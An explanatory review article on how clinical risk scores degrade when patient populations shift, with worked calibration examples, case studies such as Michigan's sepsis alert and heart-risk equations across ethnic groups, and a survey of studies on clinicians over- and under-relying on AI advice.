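# How clinicians use risk scores for patients unlike those the model was trained on

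## What happens to a risk score when the patients change?

A clinical risk score is a number, usually a probability, that a statistical model produces to estimate a patient's risk of, for example, sepsis (organ damage from the body's response to infection) during a hospital stay or a heart attack within ten years. Doctors can work out some scores on paper, while others run inside the hospital's electronic records and refresh every few minutes. Developers build both kinds from the records of past patients, called the training population, and clinicians then apply them to new patients. If the new patients differ from the training population, the score may be badly wrong with no visible sign of the error. Clinicians may then follow a bad score, or learn to distrust the scores and dismiss a good one. Hospitals can warn clinicians about particular patients, teach them where the score fails, or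 update the model, but the case for each remedy depends on what has gone wrong.

### From past records to a decision

Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, set out the usual way of building such a model. The builders collect records in which the outcome is already known. They then search a family of formulas for the one whose predictions fall closest to what happened, for example by minimising the average squared error

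(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

where xᵢ stands for the data on patient i, f(xᵢ) for the predicted risk, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 if not. What the builders would really like to minimise is the error on future patients. Nobody can compute that, so the average over past records stands in for it, and the substitution is only as good as the resemblance between the two groups. More records from the same source do not help if the source itself is lopsided. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a 2017 competition to predict from a chest scan who would get a lung cancer diagnosis within a year. The scans came from smokers without recent illnesses such as pneumonia, so even a winning model might mistake the marks of some other disease for cancer once a hospital used it on everyone.

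The probability affects a decision through a threshold above which somebody is supposed to act. The sepsis model of Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, is typical. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first version worked in two county emergency departments, where the software rescored each patient every 15 minutes. Once the score had reached 6, an alert interrupted any doctor or nurse who opened the chart. An error in a score therefore matters most when it moves a patient across the threshold. If the rule is to act at 20%, an error that changes a score from 15% to 25% matters much more than one that changes it from 35% to 45%.

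A risk score can be good in two different ways, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. If a score is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a score of 20% have the outcome. Halving every patient's score would then make the predicted risks too low, but it would not change discrimination because the patients would stay in the same order.

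The older Pooled Cohort Equations and the newer PREVENT equations both estimate American patients' ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. In *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, the two ranked the same people about equally well (0.730 and 0.727 on a measure like the AUC). But depending on the risk category, the number of events that occurred was only 50% to 64% of what the older equations predicted, compared with 81% to 115% of what the newer ones predicted. A doctor could use either to decide which patients to see first, but the choice matters when deciding whether a patient's risk is high enough for a drug, because the older equations overestimated risk.

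### Mix, frequency and relation

A population shift is a difference between the patients a risk score was trained on and the patients clinicians now use it for. The term covers several kinds of change, which have different effects.

Suppose that only the mix of patients changes. A hospital opens a geriatric ward and sees more people over 80, but an 82-year-old with given test results runs the same risk as before. A score that was calibrated for every kind of patient then stays calibrated, though more patients score high. Discrimination may rise or fall, since patients are easier to rank when they differ greatly than when they are much alike. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that this is the usual pattern in prognosis, where the patient data (age, cholesterol) are causes of a later outcome. His proof assumes that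 the score is perfectly calibrated to start with and that the new patients all fall within the range of the old, conditions that real scores often fail to meet. Dockès and colleagues add that a formula too simple for its task may fit only the region where most of the training population lay, and so do worse on a new mix even though nothing about the disease has changed.

Suppose instead that the outcome becomes rarer, but patients who have it look the same as before, and so do patients who don't. This is closer to diagnosis, where the patient data (fever, a shadow on an X-ray) are effects of the condition. Van Amsterdam shows that in this case discrimination stays the same but calibration fails.

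The size of the failure is easy to work out. Take a score that is calibrated in a hospital where 10% of patients have the outcome, and move it to one where 3% do, with everything else equal. A patient gets a score of 30%. The calculation runs in odds, the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence:

- The patient's odds according to the score are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429.
- The overall odds of the outcome are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 in the old hospital and 0.03 / 0.97 = 0.0309 in the new one.
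- The patient's corrected odds are 0.429 × (0.0309 / 0.111) = 0.119.
- As a probability, that is 0.119 / 1.119, or about 11%.

A head count gives the same result. In the old hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients have the outcome. Suppose 30 of those 100, and 70 of the other 900, get a score of 30%. In the new hospital, only 30 of 1,000 patients have the outcome. The same share of each group gets a score of 30%, which is 9 of the 30 and about 75 of the other 970. The real risk at that score is therefore 9 out of 84, or 11%. By the same arithmetic, a score of 50% now corresponds to a risk of about 22%, and a clinician who acts at 20% is treating patients whose real risk is as low as 6.5%. The ranking of patients has not changed, so checking the AUC would not reveal the problem.

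*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) cites a model for acute kidney injury that produced more and more false positives as the condition became less common over the years.

The correction in this example depends on everything else being equal. If the outcome is rarer in the new hospital only because its patients are younger, and the score already takes age into account, then a score of 30% still means a 30% risk and the correction would introduce an error. The fall from 10% to 3% is the same in both cases, so someone has to compare scores with outcomes at the new hospital to tell them apart. That comparison is also the first step in recalibration, which adjusts a model's output to match observed risk.

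The relation between patient data and outcome can also change, so the same findings indicate a different risk. For example, a detectable level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, used to mean a heart attack almost every time. After a laboratory adopts a more sensitive test, detectable levels also appear in many other conditions. No single correction factor can fix this, because the error differs from patient to patient. The change can worsen both discrimination and calibration.

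Thin but fairly consistent evidence suggests that calibration is more fragile than discrimination when the data change. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) covers 15 studies of clinical models whose data had shifted over time. Calibration had worsened in all 11 studies that checked it. Discrimination had worsened in only 3 of the 12 that checked it, and all 3 drew on a single hospital. The most commonly reported change was in how often the outcome occurred (eight studies), followed by patient mix (three) and the relation between data and outcome (two). The review included only studies that had tried a remedy, so it probably overstates how often scores deteriorate.

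That is a little at odds with van Amsterdam's argument that prognostic models should stay calibrated when the mix of patients changes. The most likely explanation is that in practice the mix of patients is rarely the only thing that changes. He notes that calibration can fail when an unrecorded factor outside the model changes too. He tested his theory on 1,170 re-evaluations of cardiovascular models. As the theory predicts, the AUC varied more between settings for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, with about eight times the variance. But only 16 of the re-evaluations were of diagnostic models, and he had no calibration figures to test what the theory predicts about calibration.

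### The single unusual patient

An out-of-range patient is one whose characteristics, alone or in combination, were rare or absent in the training population. Such patients turn up even in hospitals where nothing has changed. For example, a very slow pulse is common in athletes and high blood lactate is common in intensive care, but the training records may include nobody with both. The formula still produces a score for such a patient, and separate software is needed to detect the mismatch. Challen and colleagues point out that machine-learning systems are poor at recognising these cases and continue to make confident predictions.

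A patient unlike any in the records is a separate problem from a population shift, and either can occur without the other. In the 10%-to-3% example, every patient is of a familiar kind, yet every score is wrong. A score can also be perfectly calibrated across a hospital but worthless for the one patient in 500 who resembles nobody in the records. The hospital can detect a population shift by counting alerts and outcomes, but one unusual patient has no visible effect on those counts, so a person or software has to check that patient individually.

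### Michigan's sepsis alert

Covid-19 caused the best-known population shift in this field. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), reports that the University of Michigan's hospital had to turn off its Epic sepsis alert in April 2020 because it was firing spuriously. The letter attributes this to a change in how the data related to the outcome. Before the pandemic, a fever on the ward was reasonable evidence of bacterial sepsis, but by April it often meant Covid. The hospital's clinical AI committee, chaired by one of the letter's authors, decided to turn off the alert.

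Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first Covid admission, when nurses complained that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later measured the change in alerts across four health systems. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first Covid case to 21% three weeks after it. This was partly because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, the number of inpatients had fallen by 35%, and those who remained were sicker. But the total number of alerts per day also rose, from 953 to 1,363, which the fall in patient numbers cannot explain.

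Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right, so the letter's word "spurious" is less certain than it sounds. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with Covid during the first wave went to intensive care or died. Some of the extra alerts may well have pointed to people who were dangerously ill, though not with the bacterial sepsis the hospital had designed its response for. The counts do show that the burden on staff jumped within weeks, and nurses noticed before anyone had done a formal analysis.

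Michigan evidently turned the old alert back on, since it was in use again when the hospital moved to Epic's second version in November 2024. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that version there and at three other health systems, where sepsis rates ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta a threshold of 37. At those thresholds, a patient with a score of 20 would set off the alert at Michigan but not at Emory, even though every site had first tuned the model on its own records. Moving a score or a threshold from one hospital to another is therefore enough to cause a shift, even without a pandemic.

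### What frontline clinicians should watch for

Finlayson and colleagues sort shifts by their cause, into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour. These classes cut across the statistical ones above. In their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* they give the studies behind each example:

- **Technology.** A model that predicted deaths in intensive care deteriorated suddenly when the hospital changed its record software, because the new software stored identical measurements in a slightly different form.
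- **Population and setting.** A model for the course of rheumatoid arthritis had an AUC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital.
- **Behaviour.** When American payment rules for sepsis changed, recorded diagnoses of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight. It is hard to believe that the disease had done the same.

The letter then gives clinicians a fairly demanding monitoring role. They should notice when a score differs from their own judgment and consider whether their practice is unusual or has recently changed. They should tell the hospital's AI committee about new devices, documentation templates and treatments, about scores that seem to run high or low in some group or season, and about patients unlike those their service normally sees. The committee should make reporting easy and tell those who report what came of it.

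The letter gives expert advice but does not test whether clinicians can follow it. The Michigan nurses' experience supports the advice, but a flood of alerts is about the most visible form a failure can take, and a loss of calibration would be much harder to notice at the bedside. Suppose a clinician in the 3% hospital has looked after ten patients with a score of 30%. If the score were well calibrated, about three of them would have had the outcome, but at this hospital only about one will have. Yet a well-calibrated score would also produce one or none in ten about 15% of the time, so even a clinician who remembered every case accurately could not be sure the score was wrong. With ten-year heart risk, the clinician will hardly ever see the outcome in time to learn from it. Treating disagreement with one's own judgment as a warning sign is also awkward, because clinicians use a score partly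 because it may pick up what they have missed, and the disagreement alone does not show which of the two is wrong.

### Heart-risk scores across ethnic groups

American cardiology bodies published the Pooled Cohort Equations in 2013 with versions for White and Black adults only, and advised doctors to use the White version for nearly everyone else. The training population left out South Asians. Mantri, Merchant and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of the pooled cohort equation in South Asians*, applied the equations to 1,835 South Asian members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, and counted their heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths over ten years.

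| Risk category by the equations | Patients | Mean predicted risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1,186 | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| 5% to below 7.5% | 191 | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| 7.5% to below 20% | 368 | 12.0% | 14.1% |
| 20% and above | 90 | 27.1% | 33.3% |

In the lowest risk category, the score predicted that about 21 patients would have an event, but 58 did. Chance could not explain this gap, though it could explain the gaps in the two higher categories. The gap also matters most in the lowest category, because the guidelines of the time did not recommend statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) for these patients.

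The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Among low-risk patients who never took a statin, the gap was small (1.4% predicted, 2.1% observed) and could be due to chance. Some of those who started statins during the ten years may have done so because of a heart attack. The study also required complete follow-up unless the patient had died, so members who left the health system in good health were not counted, which would raise the observed rate.

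The equations' builders had also left out Hispanic adults, but the error for this group was in the opposite direction. In *Hispanic/Latino ethnic background and genetic ancestry*, Nriagu, Flores Rosario and colleagues (2025) followed 966 Hispanic adults. The White version of the equations overestimated their risk, predicting 78 events (8.1%) in ten years when 54 (5.6%) occurred.

*Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to doubt that all of these errors come from groups missing from the records. At Sutter Health, another Californian system, the old equations predicted too many events in every ethnic group, including White patients, who were well represented in the records. They also predicted too many for Indian patients, whereas Mantri and colleagues had found that they predicted too few. The newer PREVENT equations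 were also developed with few Asian and Hispanic people (3% and 5%). Yet they were nearly exact for Hispanic patients, with 5.8% predicted and 5.5% observed for all cardiovascular disease, while for Chinese patients they predicted about one and a half times the observed risk. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, also found good results overall and variation between Asian groups.

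In the Sutter data, Filipino and Mexican patients had similar ages, weights, blood pressures and rates of diabetes, but the PREVENT equations overestimated risk for the Filipino patients and not for the Mexican patients. Something the equations do not measure must therefore differ between the two groups. Clinicians have good reason to check a score when the training population included few patients like theirs, but they cannot tell from this alone whether the score will be too high, too low or about right. These studies measured how far the equations were off. They did not observe clinicians at work or measure how many prescriptions went wrong as a result.

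### Too much weight, too little weight

Over-reliance means giving a score more weight than its reliability for a particular patient warrants, and under-reliance means giving it less. Challen and colleagues describe something close to over-reliance, in which users give a system's predictions too much weight because they think the system is infallible or because it agrees with their first idea. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output and stop looking for evidence against it.

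Both definitions have to refer to what was knowable when the clinician decided. If the hospital where a score of 30% should read 11% has told its staff so, a clinician who still treats the patient as a 30% risk is over-relying on the score, even if the patient turns out to have the condition, as about 11 in 100 will. A clinician who dismisses a well-calibrated score of 60% for no particular reason is under-relying on it, even though the patient will be fine 40% of the time. And a clinician who overrides a score because of a finding that the model lacks, such as an obvious harmless cause for a fever, may have weighed the evidence correctly even if the patient later deteriorates.

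"Knowable" is a fuzzy standard. It includes facts the clinician did not know but could have worked out. By April 2020, for example, a nurse on a ward full of Covid patients could tell, without being told, that fever had become poor evidence of bacterial sepsis. Facts that nobody had any means of finding out are not knowable. If a doctor followed the Pooled Cohort Equations for a South Asian patient before anyone had tested them in that group, the score may have been wrong, but that alone does not show over-reliance.

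A single bad outcome is therefore very weak evidence that a clinician trusted a score too much. Suppose a clinician using a well-calibrated score sends home 100 patients, each with a 2% predicted risk of a heart attack, and two of them have one. The clinician gave the score the right weight all 100 times, but an auditor who pulled only those two charts would find a reassuring score, a discharge and a heart attack in each, and might well conclude that the clinician's trust was misplaced.

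## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice and dismiss right advice?

It is hard to tell from one patient's chart whether a clinician was wrong to trust the advice or was unlucky, so researchers compare many decisions, preferably with a record of what each clinician thought before seeing the advice. The rates of over-reliance and under-reliance they find vary with the measure and the quality of the advice. Most of the experiments used X-rays, skin conditions or suggested diagnoses instead of risk scores.

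### Three ways to measure reliance

The simplest measure is how far a clinician moves towards the advice. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, use the standard formula, called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 10%, sees a score of 30% and settles on 20%. The weight of advice is (10 − 20) / (10 − 30), or 0.5. A doctor who ignores the score gets 0 and one who adopts it gets 1. A negative value means the doctor moved away from the score.

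The formula does not measure whether the advice deserved that weight. It is also undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same, because the denominator is then zero. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on self-diagnosis, describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, the match reinforced the error. Weight of advice cannot capture this effect, because the estimate and the advice were already the same.

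A second measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the final answer matches the advice. It is more useful when researchers calculate it separately for right and wrong advice, but an answer can still match the advice by coincidence. In Nicolson and colleagues' experiment, 35% of clinicians' estimates fell within the model's range before they saw it, and 70% did afterwards. Agreement with wrong advice can also be coincidental, because a difficult case may mislead the clinician and the model independently.

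Nicolson and colleagues therefore propose a third measure, which compares the clinician's error with the model's. For each case, they check whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and whether the clinician then moved towards the model. They call it over-reliance when the clinician moves towards a worse estimate, under-reliance when the clinician fails to move towards a better one, and appropriate reliance otherwise.

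This is the only one of the three definitions that accounts for whether the advice was worth following, but it ignores how far the clinician moves towards that advice. Suppose a fetus is 22 weeks old, a clinician first estimates 20 weeks, and the model estimates 25. The model's error is larger, so any move towards its estimate counts as over-reliance, even if the clinician's final estimate is exactly 22.

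Risk scores pose a more serious difficulty, because they give a probability, while each patient either has the outcome or does not. Suppose that a perfectly calibrated score gives a group of patients a 20% risk, and a doctor who first thought 10% moves up to 20%. The outcome never happens in 80 of every 100 such patients, and for them the doctor's 10% was closer to the truth than the score's 20%. Under the definition, those 80 cases would count as over-reliance, although the doctor was right to move in all 100. Averaging squared errors over the whole group removes the paradox, because the score's error (0.160) is lower than that of the doctor's first estimate (0.170). Nicolson and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to probabilities, but this would require judging groups of patients rather than single cases.

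In their own small experiment, nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first alone, then at least a day later with the model's estimate, and then again with an explanation of it. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and the further fall to 14.3 with the explanation could be due to chance. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. With the estimate alone, their reliance was appropriate for 66% of images. With explanations added, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

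Participants varied widely. With the estimate alone, two were within the model's range every time, and another was within it for only 29% of images. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, and they are not trained to judge age by eye. They therefore had more reason to defer to the model than a cardiologist would have with a heart-risk score, so the amount of under-reliance is rather surprising.

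### Following wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on over-reliance among clinicians. The researchers gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a model deliberately given a systematic bias, such as treating old age as a sign of pneumonia, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points.

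Some of the clinicians also saw an explanatory image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used, which could have exposed the bias. With these explanations the loss was still 9.1 points, and the small improvement may have been due to chance. The task was diagnosis, but the planted error resembles what a population shift can do to a risk score, because the model was wrong for a recognisable kind of patient and clinicians had some of the information they needed to notice.

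In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience rated mammograms alongside a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the least experienced, 25% in the middle group and 46% among the most experienced.

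Right advice also raises accuracy, so the fall from 80% to 20% cannot all be attributed to wrong advice. Separating the two effects would require the same radiologists' ratings of the same images without advice, which the figures do not include. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, finds a signal of harm from relying on AI but does not class the harm as demonstrated, because the evidence comes from single studies or limited designs.

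A randomised trial in Pakistan has a similar limitation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received the recommendations unaltered, and the other received deliberate errors in three of the six. According to Sánchez, the errors misled doctors despite this training. But the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so part of any gap between the groups reflects the benefit of good advice.

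### When the results contradict the label

In all of these experiments, clinicians had to detect an error from the case in front of them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn that a classification is wrong by seeing outcomes. This is closer to the situation of a clinician whose hospital's patient population has changed.

Two online experiments included 223 physicians in all, most often general practitioners. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were uninformative because both groups had the same chance of recovery.

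| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "high" (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "low" (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

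In the first experiment the drug worked, and the average physician gave it to about ten fewer of the "low sensitivity" patients. Going untreated lowered a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the false label led to about five fewer recoveries per physician. In the second experiment the drug did not work, but physicians still thought it was fairly effective, and more effective for patients with the favourable label.

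The physicians judged the drug about equally effective in both experiments, although it worked in only one. They may have rated it by how often treated patients recovered, which was 70% in both experiments, without comparing them with untreated patients. That would explain why they overrated the useless drug, but not why their ratings differed between the two labels, since treated patients recovered equally often under both.

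The physicians' own choices also limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show what happened without the drug. Similarly, if clinicians treat everyone with a high score on a real risk model, they never find out how many of those patients would have been fine without treatment.

Vinas and colleagues concede that following the label may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had not been told whether the AI system had been validated, so they may have reasonably assumed that it worked. Real clinicians have the patient's history and their own knowledge of the illness, but they get feedback far more slowly and less consistently than physicians who are told about recovery after every decision. The experiments are good evidence that physicians do not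 readily notice a wrong classification from outcomes, but weak evidence about how often they follow a wrong score on a ward.

### Before or after one's own judgment

The timing of advice also matters. Xu and colleagues studied this in *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026). According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia University's DBMI, nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language.

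Convincing explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

But participants who saw the advice before forming their own judgment deferred to it more, physicians included. Columbia DBMI reports the direction of that effect among physicians but not its size. The effect is consistent with the physicians' steady overall accuracy, because deferring more does little harm when the advice is right.

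Clinicians who form an opinion first can compare it with the advice, but this is hard to arrange for many risk scores. Epic's sepsis alert, for example, interrupts whoever opens the chart, so a doctor new to the patient may see the alert before anything else. Vinas and colleagues also showed the label before each decision, which they note is the most common arrangement in practice.

### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

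The most thorough study of how clinicians combine advice with their own knowledge suggests that they mostly rely on the advice too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with a model's probabilities for various abnormalities, or with both. They gave their own probability for each abnormality and said whether the patient needed follow-up.

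The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, moving their probability estimates towards the model's. The predictions improved accuracy when the model was very confident and reduced it when the model was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure but made those who were already confident less accurate.

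To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how people update their beliefs. In simplified form it is

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the model's evidence) + d × log(odds from own evidence)

The strength of the model's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. A radiologist who combined everything correctly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only what the model's output adds to the evidence the radiologist already has. The actual radiologists instead gave the model's evidence less weight than their own (b was smaller than d) and treated the two as independent, even though both came partly from the same X-ray.

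The combination is awkward, as an example with invented numbers shows. A radiologist thinks an abnormality is 75% likely, or odds of 3 to 1. The model's output, taken alone, is three times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent.

- If the model has picked up something the radiologist missed, the odds should rise to 9 to 1, or 90%.
- If the model has only picked up the same shadow, there is nothing new, and the probability should stay at 75%.
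- A radiologist who always gives the model half weight (b = 0.5) and assumes independence multiplies the odds by the square root of 3, which gives 5.2 to 1, or 84%.

The answer of 84% is too low in the first case and too high in the second, so the same habit leads the radiologist to rely too little on the model for one patient and too much for the next. Telling the radiologist to trust the model more would help the first patient and harm the second. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if people only underweighted a model's advice, it could never make their decisions worse on average, but that it sometimes will if they also ignore the overlap between the model's information and their own.

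The overlap may well be larger for risk scores. Software often calculates a sepsis score from the temperature, pulse and blood results that the doctor has already read in the chart. A doctor who is worried about a fever may then take a high score as a second opinion, even though the score is high largely because of that fever.

One limit of the study is that it defined the right answer as the average judgment of five specialist radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. Another is that the participating radiologists worked remotely on old cases, though many of them normally work for American hospitals in much the same way. Open distrust explains little of how they responded to the model's advice, since they had seen 50 worked examples and evidence of its accuracy, and only 16% thought it inaccurate.

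Overconfidence in one's own evidence may explain more. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave about the right weight to an AI's predictions but too much to their own information. The participants were not clinicians, and the authors contrast the result with the radiology study, which found that people gave the AI too little weight. Publishing a score's accuracy will do little to help a doctor whose main mistake is overrating bedside judgment.

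Physicians also appear to under-rely on advice in written diagnosis. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 92%, so physicians would presumably have done much better by copying its answers.

### Scores and alerts in everyday use

Field studies show what clinicians do with advice at work but seldom establish whether the clinicians were right. In *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed a sepsis alert at five hospitals for two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, an unusually high share. Of those, they confirmed 38% and dismissed or left unconfirmed the other 62%.

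The 62% figure does not measure under-reliance, because all sepsis alerts also fire for some patients without sepsis, and a clinician who rules out sepsis after looking at the patient has used the alert as intended. Measuring under-reliance would require counting the patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed despite good evidence at the time that the alerts were right. A rise in the override rate could mean that clinicians have become careless or that the score has become worse.

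An accurate score can also have little effect on care. ReachMD, a medical education service, reports on a randomised trial of a mortality risk score at one emergency department. The score predicted death better than the physicians did, but hospital admissions, intensive care admissions and length of stay were similar whether or not physicians saw it. For 46.8% of patients, the score was about what the physicians had expected, so it gave them no reason to change their plans. It was higher than expected for 26.6% and lower for 24.6%. In those cases, physicians may have ignored the score, or there may have been nothing useful to do differently. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit on most of these outcomes.

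*Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* describes a dashboard that estimated which emergency patients would need admission. The estimates stayed accurate and well calibrated, but staff did not use them routinely and became less optimistic about the tool's practical value. Optimism seemed to fall more among nurses than among physicians, perhaps because nurses had less power to act on the predictions and could not, for example, create a bed for a patient who would soon need one.

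The sharpest fall in use was for a system that gives recommendations rather than risk scores. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. According to Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, the evaluation lasted four weeks and covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the tool and one without. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but physicians' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% during the study.

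Use also fell within shifts. With each additional hour on shift, the odds that a physician would open the tool fell by 28%. At that rate, a physician with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift has a 21% chance after four hours and about a 7% chance after eight. The separate decline over the four weeks could be due to fading novelty as easily as to tiredness. Yesil blames exhaustion, but the data record hours worked, not tiredness.

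Such a decline is not inevitable. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found that clinicians in 16 primary care clinics run by Penda Health used a similar tool in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations, and that uptake rose over three months. By the end, uptake was above 60% in seven clinics but remained near 40% in others.

| Study | Who took part | What they received |
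|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues | Clinicians at five hospitals | True risk score: sepsis alert |
| ReachMD | Emergency physicians | True risk score: risk of death |
| *Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* | Emergency nurses and physicians | True risk score: chance of admission |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 227 radiologists | Probabilities of abnormalities on X-rays |
| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians | Labels predicting response to a fictitious drug |
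| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Diagnostic predictions for written cases |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Suggested mammogram categories |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 ultrasound clinicians | Estimated age from fetal images |
| Xu and colleagues | Nearly 800 lay people, students and physicians | Skin diagnoses with explanations |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Physicians in Pakistan | Suggested diagnoses for written cases |
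| *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* | Emergency physicians | Language-model recommendations |

None of the three studies of actual risk scores deliberately introduced an error or compared how much clinicians relied on good and bad scores. The experiments that did so used other kinds of advice. The closest is the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which gave radiologists probabilities, but an X-ray reading estimates whether a condition is already present, while a risk score often estimates what may happen later. Clinicians have less to check a prediction against, so they could over-rely on risk scores more than on image readings. But a number alone may also persuade them less than a named diagnosis.

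### Why the same clinician may do both

More experienced clinicians are generally less likely to follow wrong advice, as in the mammography and skin studies, but experience does not reliably predict how an individual will respond. Nicolson and colleagues found that age, years of experience and prior opinions about AI did not predict who would do better with explanations, though with only ten participants they could have missed anything but a very strong effect. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, neither a favourable attitude to AI nor a belief that this system was reliable detectably changed how physicians treated patients.

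Long-term use of AI may also weaken the skill that lets an experienced clinician catch an error. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors' rate of detecting precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. The drop is a reason for concern, but the study doesn't establish that AI caused it, because something else could have changed over the same period.

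The evidence is mixed on whether a heavy workload increases over-reliance, as is usually assumed because busy clinicians have less time to check. In the emergency department, longer hours were associated with not opening the tool at all. In the pathology experiment in *What's the Difference?*, time pressure made matching advice less likely to reinforce a wrong estimate. The form of the advice probably matters, because a tired doctor can easily neglect a score that requires opening a separate program, but can also easily accept one that is already on the screen.

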